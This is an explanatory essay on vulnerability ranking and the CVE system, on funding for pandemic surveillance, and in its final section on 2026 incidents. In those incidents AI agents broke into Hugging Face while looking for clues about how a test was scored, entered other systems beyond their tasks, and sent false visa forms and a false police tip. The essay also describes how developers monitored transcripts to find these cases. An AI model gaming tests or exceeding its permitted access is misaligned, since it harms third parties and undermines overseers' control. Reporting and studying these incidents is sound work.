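1. Chen reported the flaw privately on 24 November to the Apache Software Foundation, whose volunteers maintain Log4j. Apache is one of several hundred organisations that may assign CVE numbers, and it reserved CVE-2021-44228 two days later.
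2. Someone published working attack code on 9 December. Apache announced a patched version and published the CVE record the next day.
3. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, took in the record. Its analysts added a severity score, the type of programming mistake and a list of affected products that software can read. NIST calls this work *enrichment*. Log4Shell scored 10, the maximum.
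4. Companies used scanners to compare such lists with the software on their machines, then installed patches. CISA gave federal agencies until 24 December.

The internet company Cloudflare later found attacks from 1 December, nine days before defenders had a CVE record to look up. The first patch was also incomplete. Analysts gave the remaining flaw its own number and a severity score of 3.7, then raised the score to 9.0 within days, after researchers found that attackers could do more with the flaw than first thought. A team that had sorted its work by the first score would have left that flaw until last.

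### Three ways to rank flaws

The severity score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which FIRST maintains. It runs from 0 to 10 and measures how easily an attacker could use a flaw and how much damage would follow. In version 3.1, which many databases still use, an analyst adds two parts and rounds up to one decimal place:

exploitability = 8.22 × attack route × complexity × privileges needed × victim's involvement

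impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity (whether the data are still correct) and availability. Each is 0 for no loss, 0.22 for some and 0.56 for a serious loss. Suppose anyone on the internet can use a flaw to take complete control of a program, without a password or any help from the victim. The flaw's exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 3.9, and its impact is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³), or about 5.9, which gives a score of 9.8. If the victim first has to click on a link, the last factor in exploitability falls from 0.85 to 0.62 and the score falls to 8.8. Log4Shell scored 10 under a slightly different formula, which applies when the damage can spread beyond the vulnerable program.

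Neither formula depends on whether anyone is exploiting the flaw. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), also from FIRST, estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Its statistical model is trained on past attacks to identify features, such as published attack code, that make a flaw attractive to attackers. FIRST updates the estimates daily. The estimates cover attacks anywhere in the world, so a score of 60% does not mean that a particular company has a 60% chance of being attacked.

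CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue (KEV) includes only flaws with reliable evidence of real attacks. CISA created the list in 2021 and told federal agencies to fix its entries by set dates, but did not penalise agencies that missed them, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. The list has few false alarms, but a flaw can be added only after attackers have used it against someone.

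FIRST compared two simple rules in 2023, using about 139,000 flaws and the attacks seen over 30 days. Each flaw a rule selects counts as an alarm, and the alarm is real if attackers used the flaw.

| Rule | Share of all flaws to fix | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix everything with a CVSS score of 7 or more | 57% | 4% | 82% |
| Fix everything with an EPSS score of 10% or more | 3% | 65% | 63% |

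The EPSS rule needs about a twentieth as much work as the other rule but misses more than a third of the attacked flaws. FIRST was testing its own model, using the same kind of attack data it had trained the model on. The test treats attacks that no sensor recorded as if they never happened, which probably makes both rules look better at catching rare, targeted break-ins than they are.

### When the rankings disagree

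Suppose a hospital's security team has 20 unfixed flaws and time to fix two this week. Sixteen of them rank low on every scale. The other four are these:

| Where the flaw is | CVSS | EPSS | On CISA's list | Loss if an attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient database, reachable only from inside the hospital | 9.8 | 3% | No | $2 million |
| Office printers | 9.1 | 0.5% | No | $50,000 |
| Public web page of visiting hours | 7.5 | 60% | No | $10,000 |
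| Gateway through which staff log in from home | 6.1 | 1% | Yes | $1 million |

The team would fix the database and the printers if it ranked the flaws by CVSS, or the web page and the database if it used EPSS. CISA's list would lead it to fix the gateway but wouldn't help it choose a second flaw to fix.

The team can combine the scales by multiplying the chance of an attack by the loss. That gives an expected loss of $60,000 for the database, $6,000 for the web page and $250 for the printers. Attackers are already using the gateway flaw, and evidence of real attacks should outweigh a forecast, so the team treats the chance of an attack as close to 100% and the expected loss as close to $1 million. It should fix the gateway and the database. None of the three scales alone would have selected that pair. The dollar figures are guesses and the EPSS scores are not the hospital's own odds, so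 the expected losses are good only for comparing flaws. But the web page's expected loss would have to be ten times as large before it displaced the database.

Attackers also use flaws with modest severity scores. In the first week of September 2026, decoy computers recorded attempts to exploit a Citrix flaw from 2023 rated 6.1, as well as several flaws rated 9.8, according to Zero Day Clock.

In June 2026 CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and let them defer the rest. Agencies now ask four questions, which Cornelißen lists: whether attackers can reach the system from the internet, whether the flaw is on the exploited list, whether attackers can automate the whole attack, and whether they would gain partial or full control. In the worst case an agency has three days to fix the flaw and must also check whether someone has already broken in. *2026 CVEs Pass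 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) adds the importance of the system to the business. This matters in the hospital example because it distinguishes the patient database from the printers.

### The NVD backlog

All these methods need someone to describe each flaw properly. On 12 February 2024, NIST's analysts almost stopped adding detail to new records. NIST blamed the growth in software and a change in support from other agencies. VulnCheck found that by late May the analysts had not examined 11,885 of the 12,720 flaws added since that date. NIST hired a contractor and hoped to clear the backlog by the end of September, but by then more than 18,000 flaws were awaiting analysis.

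The flaws were still public, with their CVE numbers. But many scanners rely on the NVD's product lists, and a scanner cannot match a flaw to a company's machines if nobody has recorded which products have it. Some security companies and CISA began publishing the missing details.

The analysts later worked much faster but still fell behind. They enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, according to The Hacker News (2026). That was about 6,000 fewer than the number of new flaws. In the first three months of 2026, submissions were nearly a third higher again. "Our ability to keep up is just not there," Harold Booth of NIST told a conference in April, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

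NIST announced that month that it would no longer try to analyse every flaw. Its staff now give priority to three groups, which AlgeriaTech lists:

- flaws on CISA's exploited list, which they aim to enrich within one working day
- flaws in software that the federal government uses
- flaws in critical software, such as programs that control networks or have special privileges

NIST still publishes the other records, and users can email to request analysis of one. MeriTalk reports that NIST moved the unexamined flaws from before 1 March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled". NIST has therefore dealt with the old backlog mainly by no longer promising to work through it.

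The choice was reasonable, since 100,000 flaws would take the analysts more than two years even at their record pace. But a small clinic may depend on software that no federal agency uses, and flaws in that software get the quick analysis only after attackers have exploited them.

NIST will also stop routinely calculating its own severity score when the organisation that assigned the number has supplied one. That organisation is often the software's maker, which knows the product best but may prefer its flaws to look minor. Those who find flaws can overrate them. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, cites an analysis in which Anthropic's AI model Claude rated 91.5% of its findings high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

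### The surge of 2026

FIRST forecast 66,000 new flaws for 2026, and the list passed that total in September, according to DefectDojo's *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning* (2026). Greig reports Google figures showing that monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. By mid-November, the year's total had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025.

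VulnCheck, whose catalogue of exploited flaws had 1,363 entries for 2026 by then, reports that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. Because the total number of flaws has doubled, attackers are exploiting about twice as many. The median time from publication to exploitation also fell, from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, according to VulnCheck figures cited by Cornelißen.

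The 1.4% figure is less reliable than it looks, because catalogues differ in what they accept as evidence of an attack. Google's researchers counted 141 exploited flaws from January to August, while the catalogues that Zero Day Clock combines added 674 over the same months. Zero Day Clock does not divide exploited flaws by published ones, largely because letting more organisations issue CVE numbers raised only the published count.

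By any of these counts, though, a team that can fix a tenth of its list could fix every flaw that attackers will use, if it could identify them in advance. The surge makes those flaws harder to identify by adding tens of thousands of records to search.

### Discovery has outrun repair

Somebody also has to write each patch. The AI company Anthropic (2026) publishes figures on this for Project Glasswing, in which it uses Claude to search open-source programs for flaws. By 2 November 2026 the project had reached these totals:

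| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Checking and patching are both bottlenecks. Anthropic describes human checking as the slowest step, and five-sixths of the possible flaws had not been through an outside review. Of the flaws that reached a maintainer, only about 12% had a patch. In May the share was 6% (97 of 1,596), according to figures that Coopersmith (2026) passed on to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Although the share with a patch had doubled, the number of reported flaws without one had risen from about 1,500 to about 4,500.

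Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck got a harsher result from Anthropic's public ledger, which tracks individual findings. He counted 217 findings marked as fixed and 4,866 that maintainers had received but not fixed, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Cornelißen explains that the 217 are entries with the status "fixed", while the other repair total, 629, includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they replied to Anthropic.

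Garrity also found that the ledger had gained 4,613 visible entries but only 15 fixes since 8 September (VulnCheck, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). Many maintainers had probably had their reports for only a few weeks, so the figures make repair look slower than it will turn out to be. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and Anthropic sells the model that finds the flaws, so both have a commercial interest in how people read the ledger. Even by Anthropic's count, seven out of eight reported flaws had no known patch.

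Some of the reports did not describe real vulnerabilities. The outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without that review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. The maintainer of curl, a data-transfer program used by a vast number of devices, published 34 reports from Anthropic. He had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six as minor, and nine were still waiting. About three-quarters of the 25 he had judged were therefore false alarms. Curl may not be typical, but unpaid volunteers sorting such reports can suffer from alert fatigue as much as paid analysts do.

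Since 26 October curl has accepted reports of low and medium severity only in public, so that more people can help to assess and fix them. This abandons coordinated disclosure for minor flaws, which made up more than 90% of curl's reports in recent years. Attackers can read these reports too, but curl's maintainers judged that a risk worth taking to save their time for serious flaws. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts maintainers' deadline for serious flaws from 90 days to 30, starting in January 2027, on the grounds that someone else's AI is increasingly likely to find the same flaw.

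Fixes do not always enter the databases either. Anthropic notes that some maintainers release a fix without publishing any notice. A company that relies on CVE records to decide what to update would then have no reason to install it.

### The day CVE nearly stopped

On Tuesday 15 April 2025 MITRE warned CVE's board that the contract under which it ran the list would expire the next day. The United States government paid for the work through this single contract between CISA and MITRE. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) found an award of about $40 million the year before, while The Record's *Future of CVE Program in limbo as CISA, board members debate path* gives $57.8 million for a contract that also covers related programmes.

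MITRE said that the website would stay up but that nobody would list new flaws after 16 April. In a letter that quickly leaked, it predicted damage to national databases, security tools and incident response. Matt Tait, an executive at a security company, told KrebsOnSecurity that companies would have to watch many separate sources for news of flaws, and would probably leave some dangerous ones unpatched for longer. Several people close to the programme said that its budget had been settled at the last minute in the past too.

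That night CISA used an option in the contract to extend it by 11 months. It announced the extension on Wednesday morning, according to Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse*. Hours earlier, some of CVE's board members had announced a non-profit body, the CVE Foundation, to take over the programme. They said the board had long worried about tying a worldwide resource to one government.

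Matt Hartman, a senior CISA official, later said there had been "no funding issue", only a contract administration problem that CISA had solved in time. The list kept running without a break. But nobody outside the two organisations could have known on Tuesday afternoon that it would, and a missed signature would have stopped new entries just as a lack of money would.

In September 2025 CISA said that it should lead the programme, because private owners might put profit ahead of openness about flaws. Board members answered that the government was one of about 470 contributors. According to figures cited by The Record, American taxes had paid for only 9.6% of the entries added in the previous six months. Most of the rest came from companies and foreign agencies that number flaws at their own expense. But that figure understates the government's part, because everyone who issues numbers depends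 on the central system that the contract pays for.

By early 2026 CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract. The board learned on 21 January that there would be "no funding cliff in March", according to CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026). Pete Allor, a board member who helped found the CVE Foundation, understood that the programme no longer competed for leftover money and now had a protected line in CISA's budget. The foundation began to reconsider its plans.

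The terms of the contract remain secret. MITRE has refused a board member's repeated requests to see it, and a freedom of information request had gone unanswered by March. The board has 24 members but mostly advises, and MITRE makes the final decisions. The programme still has one payer and one operator, and the people who rely on it cannot check how long the money will last.

### One list or several

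Other organisations have prepared for another scare. VulnCheck reserved blocks of CVE numbers so it could keep assigning them if the central system failed. In May 2025, ENISA opened a European vulnerability database that the NIS2 directive had already required it to build. Luxembourg's response team, CIRCL, started GCVE, a system in which organisations can issue numbers without asking a central body.

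Having several vulnerability lists protects users if one fails. It also reduces the influence of any single government, which matters to Europeans who do not want to send technical data to an American programme. According to CSO Online, there have been discussions about changing the EU's Cyber Resilience Act to refer to ENISA's identifiers instead of CVE's.

Separate lists could bring back the confusion over the phf flaw. Suppose two lists contain the same 100,000 flaws, and their staff correctly link 95% of the entries. The other 5,000 flaws would each look like two different flaws. Some teams would waste time looking for a second flaw, while others would fix the flaw under one name and miss a warning of attacks issued under the other. ENISA limits this risk by listing the CVE number beside its own when one exists.

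Numbering is still imperfect. Anthropic's dashboard lists two CVE numbers for one finding in open62541, a library for industrial equipment, possibly because the finding involved two coding mistakes. GitHub, which hosts many open-source projects, also issues its own identifiers, so a flaw can have both a CVE number and a GitHub identifier.

The case for a single list is strong for naming flaws but much weaker for everything else. Comparing two severity scores for the same flaw can expose a mistake or a software maker's bias. When NIST's analysts fell behind, other organisations could supply the missing details because they could use the CVE numbers to identify the flaw in each record. Competing catalogues of exploited flaws are also useful, since no single organisation sees every attack. A sensible arrangement would keep one set of numbers, funded by several governments and companies, with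 complete copies in more than one country. Anyone who wanted to score the flaws could do so.

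## Paying for the watch and testing it in quiet years

Most standing systems weaken slowly, though the CVE list nearly stopped growing overnight when a contract ran out. When these systems work well, outbreaks end early and little seems to happen, so finance ministries see a cost with no visible result and move the money elsewhere. Brookings' *Preparing for pandemics such as coronavirus* gives the example of malaria, which came back 75 times across 61 countries between the 1930s and the 2000s, mostly after governments had cut control programmes because they seemed to have succeeded.

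An agency can also lose staff while its budget is stable, so funding alone is a poor measure of what it can do. Congress gave CDC about $9.1 billion for 2026, almost the same as the year before. Trust for America's Health, which campaigns for more public health spending, reports in *Chronic Underinvestment and Recent Disruptions Have Weakened U.S. Public Health System* (2026) that by May the agency had about 3,600 fewer staff than in autumn 2024, a fall of 28%.

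### One cycle of panic and neglect

Peter Sands, who heads the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, calls the usual pattern of spending "cycles of panic and neglect". American funding to help other countries prepare for epidemics went through a full cycle around the West African Ebola epidemic. The figures below, from the health policy research organisation KFF, exclude most of the cost of fighting the epidemics.

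| Financial year | Stage | Total | Emergency money included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Before Ebola in West Africa | $366 million | None |
| 2015 | During the epidemic | $1,342 million | $909 million |
| 2017 | After it | $364 million | None |
| 2020 | COVID-19 begins | $538 million | None |
| 2021 | During the pandemic | $1,675 million | $1,000 million |
| 2023 | As the emergency ends | $1,487 million | None |

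By 2017 the total was slightly lower than before the Ebola epidemic, but some of the gain lasted. Annual funding for the civilian programmes at USAID and CDC rose from about $110 million in 2013 to $131 million in 2017, while military programmes shrank. CDC could also spend its Ebola money until 2019, so its work did not stop as suddenly as the table suggests. Funding stayed high for longer after COVID-19, but Congress cut the State Department's part for 2026, according to KFF's *Global Health Funding in the FY 2026 National Security, Department of State* (2026).

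Donors worldwide have behaved similarly. Think Global Health's *Avoiding Health Spending Panic and Neglect* estimates that they gave about $6.5 billion for pandemic preparedness between 1990 and 2021. *Global investments in pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* cites a figure showing that they gave $13.7 billion for the health response to COVID-19 in 2020 alone.

### How Canada's early-warning service stopped sending alerts

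Canada's Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) declined while its budget hardly changed. The health department began developing this news-scanning service with WHO in 1997. In November 2002 it picked up Chinese reports of an unusual respiratory illness in Guangdong, months before WHO's global alert about SARS. By 2020 its software was collecting about 7,000 articles a day and discarding about half, leaving the rest for analysts to read.

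When analysts at Canada's Global Public Health Intelligence Network found something worrying, they could email an alert to nearly 1,000 subscribers, more than half of them abroad. They sent 887 alerts in 2009, the year of the influenza pandemic, and between 21 and 90 in most other years. In 2019 they sent one, according to the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Interim report for the review of the Global Public Health Intelligence Network* (2021).

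The Auditor General of Canada's *Pandemic Preparedness, Surveillance, and Border Control Measures* (2021) links the fall to a change in 2018, after which analysts needed senior managers' approval for each alert. Nobody told the subscribers about the change. An independent panel later appointed by the health minister found no written record of who had ordered it or why. Some managers had feared that readers would mistake the alerts for official Canadian positions on events abroad, and others could not say what the alerts were for or who received them.

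The *Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) Independent Review Panel Final Report* (Bloodworth, Breton and Gully, 2021) also documents a loss of staff. GPHIN had the equivalent of 16.4 full-time employees in 2010–11 and 10.9 in 2019–20, a third fewer, while its estimated spending fell by only 9%, to C$2.8 million. The agency did not replace GPHIN's last technical adviser, who left in 2017, so the analysts had to solve subscribers' software problems themselves.

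The missing alerts probably made little difference to COVID-19, because an immediate alert would have given foreign subscribers only a very short lead. The GPHIN analyst on duty noticed the Wuhan outbreak at 10:30 p.m. Ottawa time on 30 December 2019, about an hour and a half before ProMED posted the news. GPHIN put it in the next morning's daily report, which goes only to Canadian officials. WHO heard of the outbreak from other sources within hours, and the panel saw no evidence that GPHIN could have detected it sooner.

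Canada lost far more time afterwards. The public health agency rated the virus's overall impact as low until 16 March 2020, when the country had 401 confirmed cases. The agency judged the situation on a given day and did not assess whether the disease could become a pandemic. Bloodworth and colleagues found that GPHIN had weak links to the staff who assessed such risks. They recommended keeping the alerts, replacing the technical adviser and considering whether GPHIN's own manager could approve alerts. CTV News' *Key fixes needed to Canada's early-warning system before next pandemic* reports that the government had set aside C$680 million for the agency's pandemic response, of which GPHIN received C$830,000, or about 0.1%.

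### Five ways to pay

WHO relies on two of the main funding methods, compulsory dues and voluntary grants. Dues depend mainly on the size of a country's economy, and WHO can spend them as it sees fit. In 2020–21 they covered only 16% of its approved budget. According to WHO, member states agreed in 2022 to raise them to half of the core budget by 2030–31. *World Health Organization at a crossroads* (Leclerc, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, estimates that they cover about 40% after increases in 2023 and 2025.

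Voluntary grants can bring in large sums quickly when a disease is in the news. But donors tie more than 85% of this money to particular programmes and can stop giving at any time. During COVID-19, WHO struggled to move funds to where it needed them.

The American withdrawal deprived WHO of both dues and grants. The United States had paid 22% of all dues, and its dues and grants together came to $1.28 billion in 2022 and 2023, or 16% of WHO's budget. Leclerc puts the sudden shortfall at $1.3 billion and the resulting staff cuts at 25%. The budget for 2026–27 is $6.2 billion, 9% less than for the previous two years. Core programmes, which include permanent surveillance, lost $701 million, or 14%, while the allowance for emergency operations stayed at $1 billion.

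Higher dues limited the damage to WHO's budget. WHO had raised about 85% of its core budget for 2026–27 by February 2026, and its head, Tedros, told the executive board that without the increase "we would have been in a far worse situation", according to UN News (2026). But WHO cannot force a country to pay, and the United States left WHO still owing its dues for 2024 and 2025, according to Foreign Policy for America's *Global Health*.

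Dues also cause arguments about fairness. President Trump complained in his withdrawal order that China contributed nearly 90% less than the United States. That is about right for total payments in 2022 and 2023, when China gave $160 million, but wrong for compulsory dues, of which China's share was about 15%.

A third method is to charge the industry that an agency watches. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid the FDA fees that fund much of its work on new medicines. The money arrives whether or not there is a crisis. However, the law behind the fees expires every five years, and the FDA negotiates the next set of terms with the companies it regulates, which gives them influence over its priorities. The method also requires an identifiable industry to charge, which doesn't exist for most animal viruses.

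Insurance can bring in money when a government most needs it, but the World Bank's pandemic insurance paid nothing for the Ebola epidemic that began in Congo in 2018. Even a policy with better payout conditions would pay only after an outbreak had begun, so the watch would need other funding. Insurers must also cover their costs and earn a profit, so over many years a buyer should expect to pay more than it receives.

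The last method is a reserve that releases money as soon as an event meets set conditions. During Uganda's 2022 Ebola outbreak, officials were still raising funds while the virus spread, and health workers went on strike over a lack of protective equipment, according to the Center for Global Development's *The Next Pandemic*. Congress created two reserves, in 2017 and 2019, to avoid such delays, but officials still have to decide when to use them. A reserve can look like idle money in a quiet year. For 2026, Congress cut the maximum that the State Department's global health account could put into the older fund from $70 million to $20 million.

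Dues or fees are best for funding permanent staff, who must be paid every month. A reserve is best for funding responses, because nobody can predict when they will be needed. Having several payers is safer than relying on one, since any of them may stop paying.

### Testing readiness without an outbreak

Under the IHR, governments score their own capacities every year. This costs little, but officials have a reason to score generously. In a voluntary Joint External Evaluation, outside experts review a country's evidence, visit the country, and agree on scores with its officials. More than 100 countries have had one.

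Canada received the highest possible score for surveillance in 2018, and the evaluators called GPHIN's platform a foundation of early warning worldwide. According to the Auditor General, managers took control of the alerts that same year. The evaluators could confirm that Canada had analysts and software, but the score did not show whether managers would let the analysts use the software.

Exercises test how people behave. In Cyber Storm, which CISA runs about every two years, organisers send invented reports of a cyberattack to companies and government agencies. Staff respond from their own offices using their normal procedures. This can reveal an outdated phone number or a dispute over who may shut down a system. But participants know the date in advance, so the exercise is a weak test of whether they would notice a real attack on a quiet night.

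Canada had planned a large exercise for 2020 to test its pandemic plan, including how provinces share data, but COVID-19 arrived first. From February to June that year, the federal public health agency received only 4% of case reports within the 24 hours it had requested. The exercise might have exposed this problem, but the agency had already known about gaps in its data systems for more than ten years, and a test is of little use if nobody has the money or authority to fix the problems it reveals.

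### The index that ranked the United States first

The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, gave 195 countries scores out of 100. The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9, while New Zealand scored 54.0, according to *Should policy makers trust composite indices?*. New Zealand then had far fewer COVID-19 deaths per person than either country. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* reports that most published attempts to check the index found that it failed this first real test.

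How closely the scores matched death rates depends partly on when researchers checked. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared scores with deaths per person in the United Kingdom and major European Union countries. A useful index should correlate negatively with deaths, since better-prepared countries should have fewer of them. Early in the pandemic the correlation was positive (*r* = 0.52), so countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths. By the end of 2020 the correlation had disappeared, and by July 2021 it was negative (*r* = −0.55), with scores accounting for about 30% of the variation in death rates. Vaccination had begun by then, so the later result may partly reflect how quickly each country vaccinated its people.

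The index's developers replied that they had measured the tools a country had, not how well its leaders would use them, and that their 2019 report had warned that no country was fully prepared. Some of them, including the epidemiologist Jennifer Nuzzo, published an analysis in 2023 that adjusted for unreported deaths and for the age of each population. After those adjustments, countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths, although the United States remained an exception.

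The adjustment is reasonable because countries with poor surveillance record a smaller share of their deaths. But the first part of the reply is a concession that a high score does not guarantee a good response. Think Global Health cites research in which infections and vaccine uptake were more closely linked to trust in government than to traditional measures of preparedness.

The 7-1-7 target avoids some of these problems by timing what people do in real events. A slow approval rule like Canada's would show up as a delay, even in a country with excellent laboratories. Agencies can collect these timings in quiet years too, because a cluster of measles or food poisoning tests whether a clinic calls the right office and the laboratory responds.

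Small outbreaks do not show how a system would cope with thousands of patients, so governments still need exercises. One year's results are also imprecise. If 14 of 20 outbreaks meet the target, the success rate is 70%, but with so few outbreaks, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 85%. A small country might need several years of records to tell whether it is improving.

### When an agency outlives its purpose

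Permanent funding also carries a danger, because an agency whose budget depends on a threat has a reason to exaggerate it. Outsiders struggle to tell whether the agency prevented a serious threat or the threat was never serious. After the mild influenza pandemic of 2009, critics in the Council of Europe accused WHO of causing needless alarm and questioned its advisers' links with drug companies. A review committee chaired by Harvey Fineberg found no evidence of wrongdoing but criticised WHO for keeping the names of its emergency committee members secret during the pandemic.

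Agencies also take on new tasks (*mission creep*). WHO began with a strong focus on infectious disease and now also works on chronic illness, access to health care and climate change. Its constitution allows a very broad remit, and its member states approved this work. But Leclerc notes that the mandate grew while funding stagnated, which forced WHO to choose between programmes. Since the American withdrawal, WHO has been trying to return to the work where it adds the most value.

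Some extra work keeps a standing system in practice. GPHIN expanded in 2002 to cover animal diseases, unsafe food and chemical accidents, and its analysts later monitored health risks around the 2018 G7 summit in Quebec. These tasks used the same staff and skills as watching for epidemics. A new task that needs different experts is more likely to compete with the original task for money.

A *sunset clause* makes a law or programme expire on a set date unless politicians renew it, which forces them to ask whether it is still needed. In 2014, governments launched the Global Health Security Agenda, a five-year partnership to improve outbreak preparedness, and later extended it for another five years. But a renewal date can easily fall in a quiet year or during an unrelated political dispute. The American law on sharing information about cyber threats, for example, lapsed for six weeks in 2025.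 Sunset clauses are therefore safer for special powers and new programmes than for the basic work of receiving and checking reports.

Regular outside reviews can test whether an agency is still useful while it keeps running. Canada's public health agency had 82 surveillance systems in 2021 and had not reviewed them all since 2016. GPHIN received its independent review only after the pandemic had begun. Reviews should follow a fixed schedule, and the reviewers' funding should not depend on the agency's survival. Even then, governments may ignore the findings. The BioWatch air samplers stayed in service for years after auditors questioned what they could detect.

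## How the AI incidents of 2026 came to light

Between July and October 2026, the American AI companies OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged that their AI agents had entered other organisations' computers or sent false information to government websites. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions, such as running programs or filling in forms. Enough dates are now public to time these events much as health officials time outbreaks.

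### Five cases and their dates

In July several hundred OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents were taking a test of hacking skills and looking for clues about how it was scored. Fortune (2026) dates their entry to 9 July. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the programmer Simon Willison describes the days in which OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible.

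A few weeks earlier, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved some non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May during a hacking exercise run by the testing firm Irregular. The exercise's fictional target had the same name as a real company, and the test had an unintended connection to the internet, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026).

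Anthropic's two cases involved public web forms. One of its models sent the US State Department 20 visa applications, none of which the department processed (Curi, Caputo and Fried, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, 2026). Another sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while practising tasks on randomly selected web pages (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026).

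| Case | Event | Discovery | Notice to those affected | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 to 13 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July; OpenAI made the connection on 20 July | Hugging Face already knew; OpenAI contacted it on 20 July about stolen credentials | 16 July (Hugging Face); 21 July (OpenAI) |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
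| Gemini intrusions | May | Irregular, which told the AI companies in late July | Date not public | 18 September |
| Visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | Anthropic, late September | 8 October | 9 October |
| Philadelphia tip | 18 July | Anthropic, late September | 7 October | 9 October |

The next table gives the delays in days, counting "late" in a month as the 21st onwards.

| Case | Event to discovery | Discovery to notice | Event to public disclosure |
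|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | About 4 for the victim, 11 for OpenAI | Does not apply | 7 |
| Medicare portal | 54 at most | 29 at least | 97 |
| Gemini intrusions | 51 to 91, until Google knew | Unknown | 110 to 140 |
| Visa application in May | 113 to 152 | 8 to 17 | 131 to 161 |
| Visa applications in August | 21 to 60 | 8 to 17 | 39 to 69 |
| Philadelphia tip | 65 to 74 | 7 to 16 | 83 |

The 7-1-7 target allows seven days to detect an outbreak, and only Hugging Face's own discovery came within that limit. As with Wuhan, the result depends on the starting date. OpenAI staff told a security conference in August that the sequence of events began on 7 May, during a test of an unreleased model. From that date, OpenAI took 74 days to connect its agents with the break-in.

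The technical report that OpenAI later published says that agents used an internal software store in unexpected ways to communicate in May, then compromised it in early July, causing an outage. According to Willison's timeline, OpenAI did not identify the attack on the store until 19 July. When Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, OpenAI had contacted the company to ask about the effects without knowing that its own agents were behind the breach.

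In the Medicare case, OpenAI also took at least 29 days to pass on what it had found. It may have needed some of that time to check the finding, which came from a review of billions of test and training runs. But the agent had exposed a flaw in the portal that the Australians could not fix until they knew about it.

OpenAI's message then went to an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, first saw it almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. OpenAI accounted for 83 of the 92 days before the prime minister's office knew, and the government accounted for the nine days after the email arrived. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reports that Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, complained that OpenAI had taken far too long.

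Anthropic told the State Department and the police within about two and a half weeks of finding its cases. White House officials responded that such notification was "not optional", but they named no penalty for failing to notify.

### What each observer can see

Developers have the fullest record of an agent's behaviour. They can keep a transcript of each run, with the agent's actions and often its written reasoning. In the Medicare case, OpenAI found the break-in by searching old transcripts, whereas a live monitor might have stopped it.

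Such searches can miss cases. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had entered real organisations' systems during security tests. According to GovTech, neither Anthropic nor the victims had noticed these intrusions at the time. The search missed a fourth case, from January, because it left out a set of transcripts in which Claude had internet access. Anthropic found that case in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

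Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider search that followed. Software scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Almost all the flagged transcripts were harmless, and there were too many for people to read. But a Claude model may share some blind spots with the Claude model it is checking.

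Victims can see what happens on their own computers, but usually not who is responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole attack and that the company had detected the intrusion largely with its own AI tools. The company did not say whose system it was. The agents took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed, according to Fortune (2026). That much activity gives defenders many chances to notice an intrusion, but also a lot of evidence to sort.

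A false form is harder to spot than a break-in because it looks like any other form. Philadelphia police found the tip only after Anthropic told them about it. It was in the website's records, marked as spam, and nobody had forwarded it to them. The label kept detectives from wasting time on the tip, but it also meant that nobody asked where it had come from.

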